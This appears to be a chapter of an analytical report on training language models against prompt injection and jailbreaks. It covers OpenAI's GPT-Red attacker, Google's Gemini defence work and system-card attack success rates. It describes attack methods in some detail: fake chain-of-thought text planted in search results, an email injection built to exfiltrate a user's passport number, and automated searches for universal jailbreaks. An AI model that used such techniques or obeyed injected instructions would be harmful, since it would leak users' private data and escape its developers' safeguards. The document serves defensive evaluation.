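OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished its own training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a frozen attacker, though it was far stronger than the frozen attackers in the controlled test. OpenAI has not published a test of whether GPT-5.6 would have become more robust if GPT-Red had kept learning alongside it.

Across several releases, though, the process resembles repeated rounds of attack and repair. Over about six months, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them in training each new production model. The paper on *GPT-Red* dates the first use to GPT-5.2, but the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

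OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stored "fake chain-of-thought" attacks | Probably little more than the wording | 95.9% |
| Stored attacks held out from training | Stronger attacks, other datasets, or a whole domain (coding) | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh, indirect injection | Scenarios from a public competition | 96.2% |
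| GPT-Red attacking afresh, direct injection | New attacks on hard tasks | 99.95% |
| Stored attacks by people | The attackers and the scenarios | 100% |

A fake chain-of-thought attack is text that imitates the model's own reasoning. If such text appears in a search result, the model may mistake it for a conclusion it has already reached and act on it. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, so the improvement is very large. But OpenAI collected them from an attacker that specialised in this technique, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered by attacking models of GPT-5.1's generation. The test therefore shows that OpenAI fixed a serious known weakness, but it provides less evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red hasn't found.

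The held-out attacks are a harder test. OpenAI sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held out everything to do with coding agents, and one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search. On at least one of these sets, GPT-5.6 failed against nearly half the attacks. Some of those failures may be grading mistakes, since OpenAI says noisy labels and ambiguous tasks keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

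GPT-Red's new attacks were adaptive because it could test drafts on GPT-5.6 and adjust them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in the August update to OpenAI's safety report, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The rates for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

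These rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded. If every attempt at a scenario had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one success 54% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if the successes come from a few weak scenarios. We also can't compare 3.77% with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because that figure is the share of scenarios in which the attacker found any successful attack.

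GPT-Red adapted its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its parameters were trained against older models. It might recover some of its success with further training against GPT-5.6, as the attackers in the AdvPrompter experiments did.

The grader flagged one successful human attack on GPT-5.6, but a person inspected it and found that the grader was wrong, which left the model with a perfect score. That score is limited evidence of robustness because people wrote the attacks for a competition in late 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adjusted them to its replies. Even against GPT-5.1, human testers had succeeded in few of the scenarios. A fairer test would ask skilled people to attack GPT-5.6 itself.

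### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in far more than GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 is a more capable model with other new safety training, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a version trained without the attacks. The best available evidence is circumstantial, and comes from the system cards (reports on safety tests that developers publish with new models). In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the share of known injections that successive models resisted:

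| Where the injection appears | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search results and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

The biggest improvement for connected services came with GPT-5.2, the first model the paper describes as trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The timing is consistent with that training having helped, but each release changed other things too.

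Jailbreak results modestly support the view that the attack training, rather than general improvement, made GPT-5.6 more resistant to injections. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers versions released for ChatGPT in August, likewise reports jailbreak results on a par with earlier models. If GPT-5.6 had resisted injections better only because it was a better model overall, its resistance to jailbreaks should probably have risen too. The comparison is rough, and OpenAI describes its jailbreak results as directional rather than definitive. The same results suggest that learning to resist injections does little to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

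OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in needless refusals. Most of the small models in the PIPETTE experiments lost ability. This may be because the researchers fine-tuned finished models on a narrow set of tasks, while OpenAI mixed the attacks into a huge amount of other training.

### Google's experience with Gemini

Google's account is older and less favorable to the method, but more useful in one respect, because the researchers ran new searches against the trained model and published the results next to those for its predecessor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that steal private information. In a typical case, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarize an email. The email contains text meant to make Gemini send the number to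 the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many different ones.

The researchers used three search methods. TAP works as it does for jailbreaks, except that the score depends on how close Gemini came to making the exact function call the attacker wanted. In the *actor-critic* attack, one model writes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will follow the injection. *Beam search* adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability, somewhat like GCG without gradients.

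They built the training data in three steps:

1. They wrote a large, varied set of conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three searches and gave the successful injections to a language model, which wrote thousands more in other styles.
3. They added a warning about private information to the prompt, collected the model's replies, and kept those that did what the user asked and ignored the injection.

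Gemini 2.5 learned from these examples by supervised fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning on attacks. Email was among the tools in training, and the calendar wasn't. The table shows how often the best injection from each search stole a passport number:

| Tool and search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
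| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction was 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, which Shi and colleagues describe as about 47%. Training almost eliminated random-token attacks, even on the calendar, but was much less effective against fluent ones, although the training data included both kinds.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when the researchers replayed old attacks. They took 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from the training. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Because these tools were also new to the model, an unfamiliar tool can't be the whole reason that TAP did so well on the calendar. TAP could also search for attacks against the new model. The researchers say that without the new searches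 they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

These figures may understate what the training achieved. Gemini 2.5 is much better at following instructions than Gemini 2.0, and the researchers think this made it easier to attack with fluent text. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that robustness didn't improve along with general ability. But the same three searches produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

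In the hardest case, a warning in the prompt helped more than the training. When an instruction not to reveal private information followed the untrusted text, TAP succeeded on the calendar only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had not had this training. With both the warning and the training, the rate was 6.2%. But such a warning can also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect it works so well partly because their attacks all had the same simple form.

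Google's 94.6% and OpenAI's 3.77% are not directly comparable, because Google reports the success rate of the best injection that a search produced, while OpenAI averages over all attempts. If a search produced 20 injections, and one worked in 95% of conversations while the rest never worked, Google's method would give 95%, and averaging over all 20 would give less than 5%. OpenAI did use a stronger attacker, a wider range of tasks and several rounds of training, but nobody has tested both companies' models with the same attacks and counting rule to see how much this helped.

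### What other system cards report

System cards make such comparisons harder because developers choose different tests. For its April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested only known attacks on connected services, as VentureBeat pointed out. Anthropic has published attack success rates for four kinds of agent use, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did not break down its results this way or show the effect of repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat.

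The Decoder reported how often strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that has also worked with OpenAI. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The much lower reported rate at a hundred attempts suggests that some scenarios were close to unbreakable and others quite weak. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%.

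Later Claude models did better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, single attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to VentureBeat, and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5. The tests may have changed between the two system cards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

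Both browser figures are for the model without additional safeguards. Anthropic's products can scan incoming material for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. With these safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and zero for Opus 5. Customers care about the rates with safeguards, but only the rates without them are evidence about training. *GPT-Red* names Anthropic among the developers that use reinforcement learning against attacks, but the published rates don't separate the effect of that training from everything else that changed between models.

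### Outside tests of GPT-5.6

The most demanding outside tests of GPT-5.6 looked for jailbreaks, mainly *universal* ones, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. OpenAI had already run an automated search for these, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Many jailbreaks make a model less competent, but with the protective filters off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the filters on, the attacker could solve 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the protections, the figure fell to zero, but that result covers only a replay of the same attack.

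The UK's AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one it learned of, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. The testers had advantages a real attacker would lack, including live access to the filters' verdicts and to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Still, even after hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of automated searching, skilled outsiders could find weaknesses quickly.

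These tests don't show how well GPT-Red's training works against injections, which was its main purpose. The published injection figures for GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's own tests, and TechRepublic noted in August that independent testers still needed to check whether those figures hold in other settings.

### The next model

OpenAI continued the same training for its next flagship model, released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. For direct injections, the share resisted reached 99.99%. These results again come from GPT-Red's own tests, and the model differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways.

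The jailbreak tests for Astra give more direct evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attackers than any of the GPT-5.6 injection results. In the stored tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Other tests used attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI says these attackers were held out and quite different from the ones used in training, and that Astra did better against them than earlier models. However, OpenAI built both the attackers and Astra.

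It is uncertain whether the process can keep going. *GPT-Red* predicts that the next attacker will learn more from each more robust model, and that the stronger attacker will then improve the next model. But attacks may succeed too rarely for the attacker to learn from them, as He and colleagues suspected happened with their own defenders.

At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, a group of 15 independent attempts would contain at least one success only about 3% of the time. OpenAI can work around this by also training the attacker against weaker defenders, letting it refine drafts over many queries, and giving it harder tasks on which attacks succeed more often. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker kept finding new strategies as its opponents improved, but those opponents were much easier to break than Astra.
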